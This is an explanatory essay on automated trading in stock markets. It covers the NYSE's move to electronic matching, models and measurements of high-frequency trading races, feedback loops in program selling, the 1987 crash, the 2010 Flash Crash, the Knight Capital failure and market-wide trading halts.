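A floor auction could take up to 30 seconds, but from 2007 the NYSE had to answer incoming orders within one second. London and Paris had already replaced their floors with matching engines, which are exchange computers that pair buy and sell orders by fixed rules. John Thain, who ran the NYSE, decided to have both a floor and a matching engine. During 2006 the Exchange built a system called Hybrid, which lifted the limit that had kept automatic execution to small orders, while specialists continued to hold auctions in the same stocks.

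A specialist holding an auction gathers orders and then finds one price for all of them, which is hard if a computer is meanwhile trading the same stock at changing prices. Before Hybrid, specialists used to freeze the small-order system while they held an auction. The SEC listed the freezing among their abuses when it sued them in 2003, but the specialists told Beunza and Millo that they could not have run an auction otherwise. With Hybrid, the computer took far more of the orders, and one specialist complained that "the order walks away from you".

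Hybrid was also slower than rival exchanges' systems, taking 360 milliseconds to process an order when they took about ten or fewer. Specialists and floor brokers took part in nearly 20 percent of trading in 2006 and about half that in 2007. One specialist firm returned its licence to the Exchange because it thought nobody would buy it. The NYSE's market share fell from 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009, and three of its five trading rooms closed.

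Hybrid's faults explain at most part of the NYSE's loss of business. New exchanges such as BATS and Direct Edge had cheaper technology, and some of their owners were large banks that could send them orders as customers. They also paid rebates to traders who posted quotes. Brokers would probably have moved some business to them even if the NYSE's first machine had been good. Regulation NMS also helped the newcomers by making a small exchange's quote as binding as the NYSE's, so they no longer had to persuade brokers to look at their prices.

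Thain's successor, Duncan Niederauer, spent more than $500 million on technology, including a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, where trading firms could place their computers beside the matching engine. In November 2008 he also turned specialists into "designated market makers", who gave up their advance look at the order book and traded through their own programs during the day. They still ran auctions by hand at the opening, at the close and when prices jumped past a set limit. The one-second requirement did not apply to the opening and closing auctions, which supplied up to 70 percent of some specialists' income.

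This design stabilised the Exchange's market share and kept a trading floor open. But when Beunza and Millo watched a designated market maker for an hour in 2009, he looked at six screens and no broker came to his post. The conversations in which specialists had hinted at who was selling, and why, stopped during ordinary trading hours. The NYSE's managers had tried to preserve the specialist's role and the SEC had wanted faster quotes, and neither had set out to end those conversations.

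### The speed race

Harris objected to the option that a slow specialist held over incoming orders. A standing quote on an electronic exchange reverses this by giving other traders an option against the firm that posted it. Anyone can trade at the quote until the firm cancels it, so when the stock's value changes, the first trader to reach the quote can profit.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) model the consequences. The model has one security, whose value everyone can observe, and several equally fast trading firms. Investors arrive at random and want to buy or sell immediately. One firm acts as the market maker and posts a bid just below the security's value and an offer just above it.

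When public news raises a security's value, the market maker's offer becomes too cheap. The market maker tries to cancel it while every other firm tries to buy at the old price, which Budish and colleagues call sniping. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a market maker with four equally fast rivals has one chance in five of cancelling in time. Nobody in the model has secret information or a faster computer. The market maker usually loses because it has to beat all of its rivals.

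It makes up the loss by charging investors a wider spread. To find how wide, write *s* for the spread, *J* for the size of a jump in value, and *N* for the number of firms. A sniper who reaches the old quote gains *J* − *s*/2, and nobody bothers if the jump is smaller than half the spread. Call the average value of these prizes per minute *L*:

*L* = (news events per minute) × (average of *J* − *s*/2, counted as zero when negative)

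Each sniper wins 1/*N* of the prizes and so earns *L*/*N*. The market maker earns half the spread from each investor and loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prizes. Firms are free to choose either job, so in equilibrium both must pay the same, and the number of firms cancels out:

(investors per minute) × *s*/2 = *L*

Suppose four investors a minute each trade 100 shares, news arrives once a minute and moves the value by 10 cents, and there are five firms. This table shows the results, in dollars per minute, at three half-spreads.

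| Half-spread | Income from investors | Prize for snipers | Market maker's profit | Each sniper's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 4.00 | 9.00 | −3.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 cents | 8.00 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 cents | 12.00 | 7.00 | 6.40 | 1.40 |

The half-spread settles at 2 cents, because at 1 cent nobody wants to make the market, and at 3 cents a sniper would do better to undercut the market maker's quotes. Investors therefore pay 4 cents to buy and then sell, even though nobody in this market has private information.

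If a fast connection costs a firm $1.60 a minute, five firms buy one and all break even. If the price halves, ten firms can buy one and break even. In both cases investors pay $8 a minute, and the firms spend all of it on speed. Faster equipment does not reduce what investors pay, because each race still has one winner and the prize depends only on the news and the spread. This is why Budish and colleagues blame the exchange's practice of handling orders one by one, and recommend auctions at short fixed intervals.

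Budish and colleagues compared the price of an index future in Chicago with that of a fund in New York that holds the same 500 shares. Over a minute, the two prices move almost in step. Over ten milliseconds in 2011, their correlation was only about 0.1, and over one millisecond it was close to zero. A fast firm could profit whenever one price had moved and the other had not yet followed. Between 2005 and 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The median profit from each one hardly changed, which is what the model predicts if competition affects which firm gets the profit but does not reduce it. Budish and colleagues estimate that a firm catching every opportunity in this pair of securities could have earned about $75 million a year.

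Companies spent heavily to make trading faster. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey for about $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. Because nothing travels faster than light, no message can cover the 800 miles one way in less than about four milliseconds. Firms therefore also pay to keep their computers next to each exchange's matching engine. A single rack costs up to $10,000 a month, according to the London Review of Books article, so exchanges earn money from this competition for speed and have a reason to let it continue.

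### How often the races happen

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages that firms send to the London Stock Exchange to identify races between them. It counted a race when several firms tried to act on the same quote within a tiny interval and some succeeded while others got an error message. The messages were necessary because an order book leaves out the failed attempts, so the winner's trade looks like any other. The study covered every share in the FTSE 350 index for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, a total of 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

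High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20 percent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses.

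The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Spread over all trading, the races cost investors about half a hundredth of one percent, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Defenders of fast trading can reasonably call this tiny, and they can add that fast market makers drove out slower, more expensive ones. MacKenzie (2011) recalled that a market maker's spread was sometimes as much as 25 cents a share twenty years earlier, but by 2011 was often one cent. He thought large funds had saved far more than they lost to programs that detect their orders and trade ahead of them. Part of that saving came from the switch from pricing in fractions to pricing in cents, which made a one-cent spread possible.

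The two sides compare today's market with different alternatives. Spreads can be much narrower than they were under human dealers and still be wider than they would be without races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in races across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because it extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn to markets with different rules. Budish also worked on both the model and the measurement, so the measurement is not a fully independent check, though the failed messages are hard to explain without something like a race.

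Even if the race for speed costs a trivial amount, it affects how the automated parts interact. A market maker that stops to check a surprising price will lose to one that doesn't. Firms therefore have a reason to remove the pauses in their own systems that once let people notice mistakes.

### Smaller trades and more places to trade

Section 2 compared the London Stock Exchange's figures for 1998 and 2004. The full series in the Foresight review runs to 2007, and trades kept getting smaller and more numerous. The total value in the last column is the average trade value multiplied by the number of trades.

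| Year | Average trade | Number of trades | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | £58,508 | 3.6 million | £210 billion |
| 2001 | £41,283 | 15.8 million | £650 billion |
| 2004 | £21,472 | 40.8 million | £875 billion |
| 2007 | £14,908 | 134.2 million | £2,000 billion |

Between 1998 and 2007, the value of trading on one London exchange rose almost tenfold while the number of trades rose 37-fold, so the average trade shrank. The number of trades grew by 56 million in 2007 alone. The European rules that exposed London to serious competition from other venues took effect only in November 2007, so trades were already getting smaller before trading in London spread across venues.

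In the United States, trading in a single security spread over many venues, which is called fragmentation. MacKenzie counted some 50 venues trading American shares in 2011. A matching engine is cheap to copy, and after Regulation NMS a new venue with the best quote was sure of receiving orders.

Many of the new venues were dark pools, which match orders without showing them to anyone beforehand. The Foresight review dates a sharp increase in their number to 2008 and connects it with the rules on transparency. Investors hide large orders because displaying them moves the price against them, an effect that Steve Wunsch, a pioneer of electronic exchanges, calls "toxic transparency". The wish for secrecy is older than the rules. Institutions were trading blocks anonymously on Instinet in the early 1970s, and London brokers had long matched large orders privately and paid the dealers a small commission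 for it. Hiding became more valuable once other traders had programs that could detect a large buyer from a pattern of small orders. Some dark pools also tried to keep out traders who regularly used slicing programs.

By early 2025 about half of American share volume traded away from the exchanges. Dark pools handle only part of this. Brokers also send many small investors' orders to wholesalers, which are trading firms that fill the orders themselves. Dark pools and wholesalers usually take their prices from the national best bid and offer, so half of the market relies largely on prices set on the exchanges. If the exchanges' quotes are late or wrong, venues that display no quotes will also trade at the wrong price.

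The order-protection rule is still disputed. In September 2025 the SEC held a public discussion of whether to keep it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005. Critics say the rule makes brokers pay to connect to every exchange, however small, because any of them may briefly show the best price. Repeal might cause some small exchanges to close, but trading venues would remain linked, because brokers would still owe customers the best reasonably available price and traders could still profit from arbitrage between venues.

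### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general account of systems like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by failures such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its operators cannot easily foresee or observe, and tightly coupled if a disturbance in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow argued that a system with both properties is bound to have serious accidents eventually, even if everyone is competent. He called these accidents "normal" for that reason, even though they might be rare.

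He argues that people need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and tight coupling takes that time away. Tight coupling also requires someone at the centre who can give orders quickly. But nobody at the centre understands a complex system well enough to give the right orders, so the people close to each part need freedom to act. An organisation cannot fully provide both central control and local freedom.

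The stock market of 1962 was complicated but loosely coupled. A governor could delay the opening of trading in IBM for hours while he looked for buyers. MacKenzie argues in the London Review of Books that electronic trading has made the market tightly coupled and at least moderately complex. He attributes the complexity to the connections, since trading on any single exchange is fairly easy to understand. He also warns that nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically. Testing it is difficult partly because it provides no scale for measuring coupling, so people may be tempted to decide after an accident that the system must have been tightly coupled all along. The limited evidence MacKenzie had in 2011 suggested that automated trading, if anything, made prices less volatile on ordinary days, which is compatible with Perrow's theory because the theory concerns rare failures.

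Engineers have reached a similar view. In *The global financial markets*, a companion to the Foresight review, Cliff and Northrop describe the markets as a "system of systems", a large system whose components are complete systems with separate owners and managers. Such systems usually grow by "unplanned accretion". No one has the authority to specify and test every component of the markets, as an engineer designing an aircraft can, and each exchange, broker or trading firm can change its software without asking the others.

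They compare the market to London's Millennium Bridge, which closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed when crowds walked over it. The bridge was structurally sound and nothing was wrong with the pedestrians, but together they produced a fault that inspecting the empty bridge would not have revealed.

In the United States, the markets' dependence on one another was only partly unplanned. The SEC had wanted to link the markets since the 1970s, and Regulation NMS was a deliberate attempt to do so. But nobody designed how the linked markets would behave, including how firms would compete over millionths of a second.

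Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, show why checking each part is not enough to establish how the whole market will behave. A programmer can in principle prove from an exchange's rules alone that its matching engine always serves the order with the highest priority and never leaves a bid standing at or above the best offer. But narrow spreads and stable prices also depend on what the participants do, so no one can prove them from the rules. Testing every possible sequence of events is impractical even for a tiny market. Three traders who each take four actions in a fixed order can produce 34,650 different sequences, and four traders with five actions each can produce nearly 12 billion.

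The Foresight review calls the way the market developed "fragmented innovation." Trading firms compete mainly on speed, which depends on technical details that they keep secret. Each firm improves its own system with a limited view of the others, and no participant knows the technical state of the whole. The review adds that accidents can therefore come from reasonable beliefs that turned out to be false. People may fix the fault that one accident exposes and still not know about the next fault.

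One London market maker described in the review trades on several venues, each with different rules and delays. Sometimes it sends a message to cancel an order and gets no reply, so it does not know whether it is about to buy the shares. It cannot wait for the answer, so it simulates every venue on which it trades, calculates the probability that its message arrived in time, and sends new orders based on that estimate.

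## How automated parts that work alone can fail together

Suppose a fund tries to limit its losses with a program that sells $100 million of shares each time the market falls by 1 percent. But a sale of that size also pushes the market down, say by 0.4 percent, so the program sells another $40 million. That lowers the market by another 0.16 percent and triggers more selling. This is a feedback loop, in which the effects of a change act back on it and strengthen or weaken it.

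Write *d* for the first fall and *g* for the share of each fall that the selling adds back, here 0.4. The total fall is

*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is less than 1. With one program, a 1 percent fall grows to 1.67 percent. If a second fund runs the same program, both respond to every fall, so *g* is 0.8 and the market falls 5 percent. A third fund raises *g* to 1.2, so each round of selling is larger than the last and the formula no longer gives an answer. The fall has no finite limit.

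| Programs | *g* | Fall after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 1.40% | 1.66% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.80% | 3.69% | 4.57% | 5% |
| Three | 1.2 | 2.20% | 9.93% | 32.15% | No limit |

Each fund could test its program honestly and find nothing wrong. If the fund replays past prices, those prices don't react to the program's sales, so the test shows no extra fall. A more careful test would include the program's effect on the market and show a fall of 1.67 percent, which the fund might well accept. But a fund can't find the 1.2 by testing only its own program, because that figure depends on how many other funds run similar programs, and funds keep that secret. Several quantitative funds discovered how much they had in common in August 2007, when they all lost money at once.

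The model overstates price falls because it leaves out buyers attracted by low prices. If these buyers purchase enough to cancel 0.3 points of each 1-point fall, three programs have a combined *g* of 0.9, and the fall stops at 10 percent. The model can also understate falls because it assumes that a given sale always moves the price by the same amount. If half of the standing buy orders disappear, a sale might move the price twice as far. That would raise *g* for two programs from 0.8 to 1.6, which can make a stable market unstable within minutes without any change to the programs.

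The model also does not specify how long a round of selling takes. It could take a day if people do it by telephone, or a few milliseconds if computers do it.

### October 1987

In the 1980s the finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein helped to sell pension funds a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was much like the one in the model. A fund that fears a fall can buy a put option, which gives it the right to sell shares later at a fixed price. Portfolio insurers imitated the option by using a formula to sell some of the fund's shares after each fall, hold the money as cash, and buy again after a rise. By the time the market had fallen a long way, the fund would hold mostly cash and could lose little more. Selling index futures had the same effect and cost less than selling the shares. The strategy was sound for one small fund, as long as it could sell at close to the price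 it saw.

By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares. A typical formula called for selling 20 percent of the shares after the market fell 10 percent, and it fell about that much between Wednesday, October 14 and Friday, October 16. The formulas therefore called for about $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day percentage fall up to then.

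The 1988 report of a presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady gave portfolio insurance a central role. Insurers sold futures in Chicago, and arbitrage spread the fall in prices to shares in New York. Under the insurers' formulas, the lower prices then required more sales. Other traders knew about the insurers' backlog of sales and sold before they could. According to the task force, insurers made about $4 billion of the $20 billion in futures sales that Monday, and almost $2 billion of the $21 billion in share sales on the NYSE.

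Critics replied that somebody else must have sold the other 85 percent. They added that the insurers' $6 billion was only about 0.2 percent of the value of all American shares, which seemed too little to lower their price by a fifth. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the loop depended on how much buyers were willing to take that day, which was far less than the total value of the market. The economist Richard Roll made a better objection. He compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20 percent that October, including many where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Foreign investors may have been reacting to New York, but Hong Kong had already fallen sharply on Monday before New York opened.

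In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, the physicist James Crutchfield (2009) uses portfolio insurance as an example of how the same mechanisms that work well on a small scale can drive a failure on a large one. His account of the crash starts with a small fall in Hong Kong that grew as it passed through connected markets. But he also calls the crash "still somewhat mysterious" and does not estimate how much of it the insurers caused.

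Investors could create a similar loop without following a formula. The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors in the week of the crash, and they rated the earlier price falls as more important than any other news. Three days after the crash, index futures dropped about 20 percent at the opening, when large sell orders reached the trading pit. The press identified the seller as the investor George Soros, and the drop can be explained without a portfolio insurance formula.

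The chain in 1987 was only partly automated, since people still telephoned the computers' orders to brokers and carried them out in Chicago's trading pit. This gave people a chance to hold back, and by Friday evening the insurers had sold less than a third of what their formulas called for. Other traders then had the weekend to worry about the remaining sales. Portfolio insurance probably made Monday's fall in the United States faster and deeper, but evidence from other countries makes it hard to believe that it was the main cause of the crash.

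### May 6, 2010

By 2010 computers handled nearly every step. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent almost five months working out what happened on the afternoon of May 6. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their joint findings.

Investors were already worried that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. In Chicago, standing orders to buy the E-mini, a future on the Standard & Poor's 500 index that trades only electronically, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

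At 2:32 a mutual fund group, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect the shares it owned. It used a slicing program set to target 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the group had earlier sold a similar quantity by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

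High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. These firms rarely let their holdings exceed three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. The price fell 3 percent in those four minutes. Few other buyers came forward, and the high-frequency traders began to trade with one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

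The mutual fund's program counted all of this as volume. The trades of those 14 seconds therefore allowed it to sell about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute, 9 percent of 27,000, although the firms making those trades had bought only a net 200. This loop runs through volume instead of price, but it has the same weakness as the one in the model. The 9 percent rule is a sensible way to avoid dominating the market as long as high volume means there are plenty of buyers.

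By 2:45:28 orders to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price soon began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51.

Arbitrageurs had meanwhile spread the fall to New York, where SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index and trades like a share, fell more than 6 percent in four and a half minutes.

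By then shares had a separate problem. Many market makers' programs reached their automatic shutdown limits at about the same time and stopped so that someone could check whether the prices were real. The people in charge had to decide whether the data was wrong, whether they had already lost too much money, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of market makers withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but with volume at nearly ten times its normal level, they could cover only a few of their securities. Wholesalers stopped filling most orders from small investors themselves and sent them to the exchanges, where there were fewer and fewer buyers.

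The rules required market makers to display a bid and an offer at all times. A market maker who did not want to trade could comply with "stub quotes", such as a bid of a cent and an offer of $100,000, which nobody expected to be used. But in some stocks no other orders were left, so market orders traded at the stub quotes. The falling prices also triggered many small investors' stop orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

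Over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and most securities were back to normal by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges cancelled every trade made at a price 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. Traders had feared this during the crash, because a firm that bought a share cheaply and resold it could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other. The practice of cancelling obvious mistakes was meant to protect investors, but it gave firms a reason not to buy when investors most needed buyers.

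### What caused the Flash Crash

Many people first suspected the high-frequency traders. The best evidence about them comes from *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had confidential CFTC records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted the 15,422 accounts active that day by how much each traded and how much it kept. Sixteen qualified as high-frequency traders, and they accounted for 29 percent of trading volume.

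The high-frequency traders' behaviour on May 6 looked much as it had on the three days before. Their combined holdings rarely went above 4,000 contracts, or about $200 million, and Kirilenko and colleagues write that someone looking at undated charts of those holdings could not pick out the day of the crash. When prices were near their lowest, traders who wanted to reduce their holdings sold between 10,000 and 20,000 contracts a minute. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that for more than a few seconds.

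But high-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour could make a fall worse. On normal days, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than in a second when it stayed the same. Slower market makers did the opposite and bought as prices fell. High-frequency traders also tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it changed, so slower traders got a worse one. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a quiet day, but during the heavy selling on May 6 it used up buy orders that other sellers needed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it.

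This is close to what the loop model predicts, since the market in that model can collapse without any program doing anything unusual. But the study covers the futures and not the shares, where the strangest prices appeared. Outsiders can't check its results, because the records are secret and the CFTC later closed them to academics. It also gives the official account little independent support, because some of its authors had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

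CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the attention paid to the mutual fund's order. According to CME Group (2010), the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the order ran. The fund made under 5 percent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and more than half of its trades came while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending a customer and a market from which it earned fees, but its figures fit the official account. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its selling lagged behind when volume soared.

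However, 1.3 percent is a poor measure of the order's importance, because most of the volume that afternoon came from firms that bought contracts and sold them again almost at once. The price fell because those who wanted to get rid of contracts were selling more than those who wanted to keep them were buying. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the first group sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance and the second bought about 50,000, which left 30,000 for somebody else to hold. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000 in those minutes, more than the whole imbalance. That doesn't prove the order caused the crash, because other sellers might have sold more if prices had held up.

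In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen look instead at the links between markets and present what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage broke down before prices collapsed. Yueshen explains the idea in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. As long as arbitrageurs connect a dozen venues, someone who sells on one of them can reach buyers on all of them. If the connections fail, the seller can reach only the buyers on that one venue, and the price there has to fall much further to attract enough of them, which means that *g* in the model has gone up.

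Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices for the same securities had stopped matching across venues shortly before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. After the worst had passed, the E-mini stayed cheap for longer than SPY did. At one point traders could buy the E-mini for over 1 percent less than they could sell SPY for, a gap that arbitrage would normally close in milliseconds. The mutual fund sold most of its contracts during this period. INSEAD Knowledge estimates that this cost the mutual fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the order, so the mutual fund, which was widely blamed for the crash, may have been one of its largest victims.

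Menkveld and Yueshen's account seems to contradict the official one, in which arbitrage spread the fall from Chicago to New York. Both could be right if arbitrageurs transmitted the selling to New York for several minutes and then stopped. They may also have stopped because prices had become too erratic to trust, in which case the broken links were an early symptom of the crash. Yueshen suggests that regulators could use price differences between venues to warn investors three to ten minutes ahead. Because the main evidence is a single crash, nobody can say how many false alarms such a system would raise.

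In April 2015 the American government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had placed large orders to sell E-minis, intending to cancel them, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. This is called spoofing, and he pleaded guilty to it and to fraud the following year. Researchers who examined every order in the E-mini's book, including those that never led to a trade, think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and adding that regulators agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' own report, whose account of the crash begins with a futures order.

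The Foresight review blames the crash on a loss of norms among traders. It suggests that whoever chose the mutual fund's program showed too little forethought, since using a program to slice orders does not relieve its owner of the duty to avoid disrupting everyone else. The review also reports Steve Wunsch's view that exchange officials once vetted strange trades because their reputations depended on it, and that Regulation NMS took away this discretion. The history of the NYSE floor makes this explanation plausible, though nobody has shown that better-behaved traders would have prevented the crash.

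The order of events is fairly clear, though it is unclear how much each factor was to blame. The futures order, the high-frequency firms' habits, the broken arbitrage and the market makers' withdrawal all appear in the records, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see what would have changed. Yueshen writes that "we still don't understand the true cause", and there may not have been a single cause.

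### Knight Capital

The failure of August 1, 2012 is easier to trace. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders in American shares and filled many small investors' orders. That morning the NYSE started its Retail Liquidity Program, which let firms offer small investors slightly better prices than those publicly displayed. Within 45 minutes Knight made trades that lost it more than $460 million.

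Knight had written new code so that its order router could take part. According to the SEC, which later fined the firm $12 million, the new code reused a flag, a marker in each order that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

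When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. This function split a large order into small ones and kept sending them until other code reported that the large order was complete. Knight had moved that code in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the report never came. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares.

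Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 internal emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The failure can be blamed partly on poor management at Knight, since a second technician checking the servers would have prevented it and the exchange's new programme worked as intended. But nobody at the NYSE could have known that launching the programme would revive a function that one of its members had abandoned nine years earlier. The exchanges also had no obvious reason to refuse Knight's orders, each of which was valid. On a trading floor, a broker who kept buying the same stock for no customer would soon have attracted attention. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from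 investors within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

Unlike the Flash Crash of May 6, Knight's mistake did not cause a general collapse. Prices of some of the 154 stocks moved sharply, but other firms' programs mostly profited from the mistake. Tightly coupled parts can therefore fail in different ways. Knight's connections let it destroy itself very quickly, while the connections in the Flash Crash spread the damage among firms whose programs were mostly working as intended.

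### Crashes in markets run by hand

Markets also crashed when people did all the work. In 1929 many investors had bought shares with money borrowed from their brokers. When prices fell, brokers demanded more collateral and sold the shares of customers who couldn't provide it, which lowered prices further and led to more demands. This is the same loop as in the model, but clerks carried it out by telephone and telegram.

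Hand trading could also produce absurd prices. Frederick Lewis Allen's history of the 1920s, *Only Yesterday*, repeats a story about White Sewing Machine, a stock that had once reached 48 and closed at 11 the night before the worst day of the 1929 crash. Someone, rumoured to be a messenger boy on the Exchange, bid a dollar a share and got the stock because there were no other bids at that moment. His bid worked much like a stub quote, which is set far from the market price and trades only when no better quotes are left.

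This table compares two crashes in markets run by hand with the crashes of 1987 and 2010. The figures are for the Dow, except those for 2010, which are for the E-mini.

| Crash | How people traded | Fall | Time taken | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28–29, 1929 | By hand | 23% | Two days | Until 1954 |
| May 28, 1962 | By hand | 5.7% | One day | Three days |
| October 19, 1987 | Partly by computer | 22.6% | One day | 15 months |
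| May 6, 2010 | Almost entirely by computer | 5.1% | 13 minutes | Within 23 minutes |

The table doesn't support the idea that automation makes crashes larger, though four cases can't establish a trend. The 2010 crash was similar in size to the 1962 one, and the two largest falls, in 1929 and 1987, were almost equal. Recovery from the 1929 crash took until 1954 because of the Depression, not the way people traded shares. The SEC could not find a single cause for the 1962 break either, and its study described several causes that reinforced one another.

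The clearest change was in speed. In May 1962 Edwin Stern had almost four hours to find buyers for IBM before he let it open. In 2010 the E-mini's worst 15 seconds were over before most people in the market could have understood what was happening, and an automatic pause halted trading, as a floor official might once have done. Speed also helped the recovery, as buyers returned within minutes. People who owned shares and did nothing that afternoon lost little from the crash itself. Those who had left a stop order with their broker might have sold at a very low price before they could change their minds, though the exchanges cancelled the trade if the price was low enough.

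Automation also changed how crashes spread, though its effect here is less straightforward. In 1987 the fall reached 23 countries while people were still carrying out most trades, so panic could spread without computers. The 2010 crash was new in that prices became absurd in more than 300 securities within 20 minutes. Each specialist had handled a small number of stocks, and if one panicked, others might keep trading. One firm's quoting program can cover thousands of stocks, and when it stops, they all lose a market maker at once. The firms that tried to go back to trading by hand that afternoon in 2010 no longer had enough people to do it.

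The hardest thing to establish is whether crashes are now more frequent. Nanex claims to have found similar extreme events before May 2010, and the Foresight review notes that, if Nanex is right, such events may be too common to fit Perrow's idea of a rare "normal accident". The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied the pound's brief fall of about 9 percent against the dollar on the morning of October 7, 2016. It described the fall as one of a series of such events in fast electronic markets, including some once thought too large and liquid for them. INSEAD Knowledge lists others, including a sudden drop in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

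That drop began with false news, while the Flash Crash seems to have come mostly from inside the market. In *Identifying New Classes of Financial Price Jumps with Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these kinds of event by how prices moved around each one. Prices are usually calm before a jump caused by news and unsettled after it, whereas movements tend to build up before a jump caused by trading itself and die away afterwards. They also looked at minutes in which several stocks jumped together, and a significant fraction of these had the pattern of a disturbance spreading from stock to stock rather than of a shared response to news.

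Their result suggests that loops like the one in the model operate on a small scale much more often than the famous crashes happen. It can't show that programs are responsible, because no one can tell from prices alone who was trading, and frightened people can also follow one another. There is also no good record from before automation to compare it with. The ticker tape of 1962 ran so far behind trading that a break lasting a few seconds would have been over before anyone away from the floor could see it.

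## Safeguards added after failures and what they change

During the Flash Crash, the E-mini stopped falling after an automatic five-second trading pause in Chicago. Most of the safeguards that regulators and exchanges have added since 1987 work similarly. When prices or orders pass a set limit, a program stops other programs. Each safeguard is therefore another automated part connected to the rest, and traders have to account for what it will do.

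### Halts for the whole market

The SEC introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987. Before 2020 they stopped trading only once, on October 27, 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. By 2010 a halt required a larger fall in prices, and the fall on May 6 of that year was too small to trigger one. The stock exchange IEX (2020) recalls a consensus afterwards that a halt would have helped.

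Under rules the SEC approved in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the Standard & Poor's 500 falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The earlier rules used the Dow, but IEX considers the S&P 500 a better basis for stopping shares and index futures together. Stopping shares in New York does little good if index futures keep falling in Chicago.

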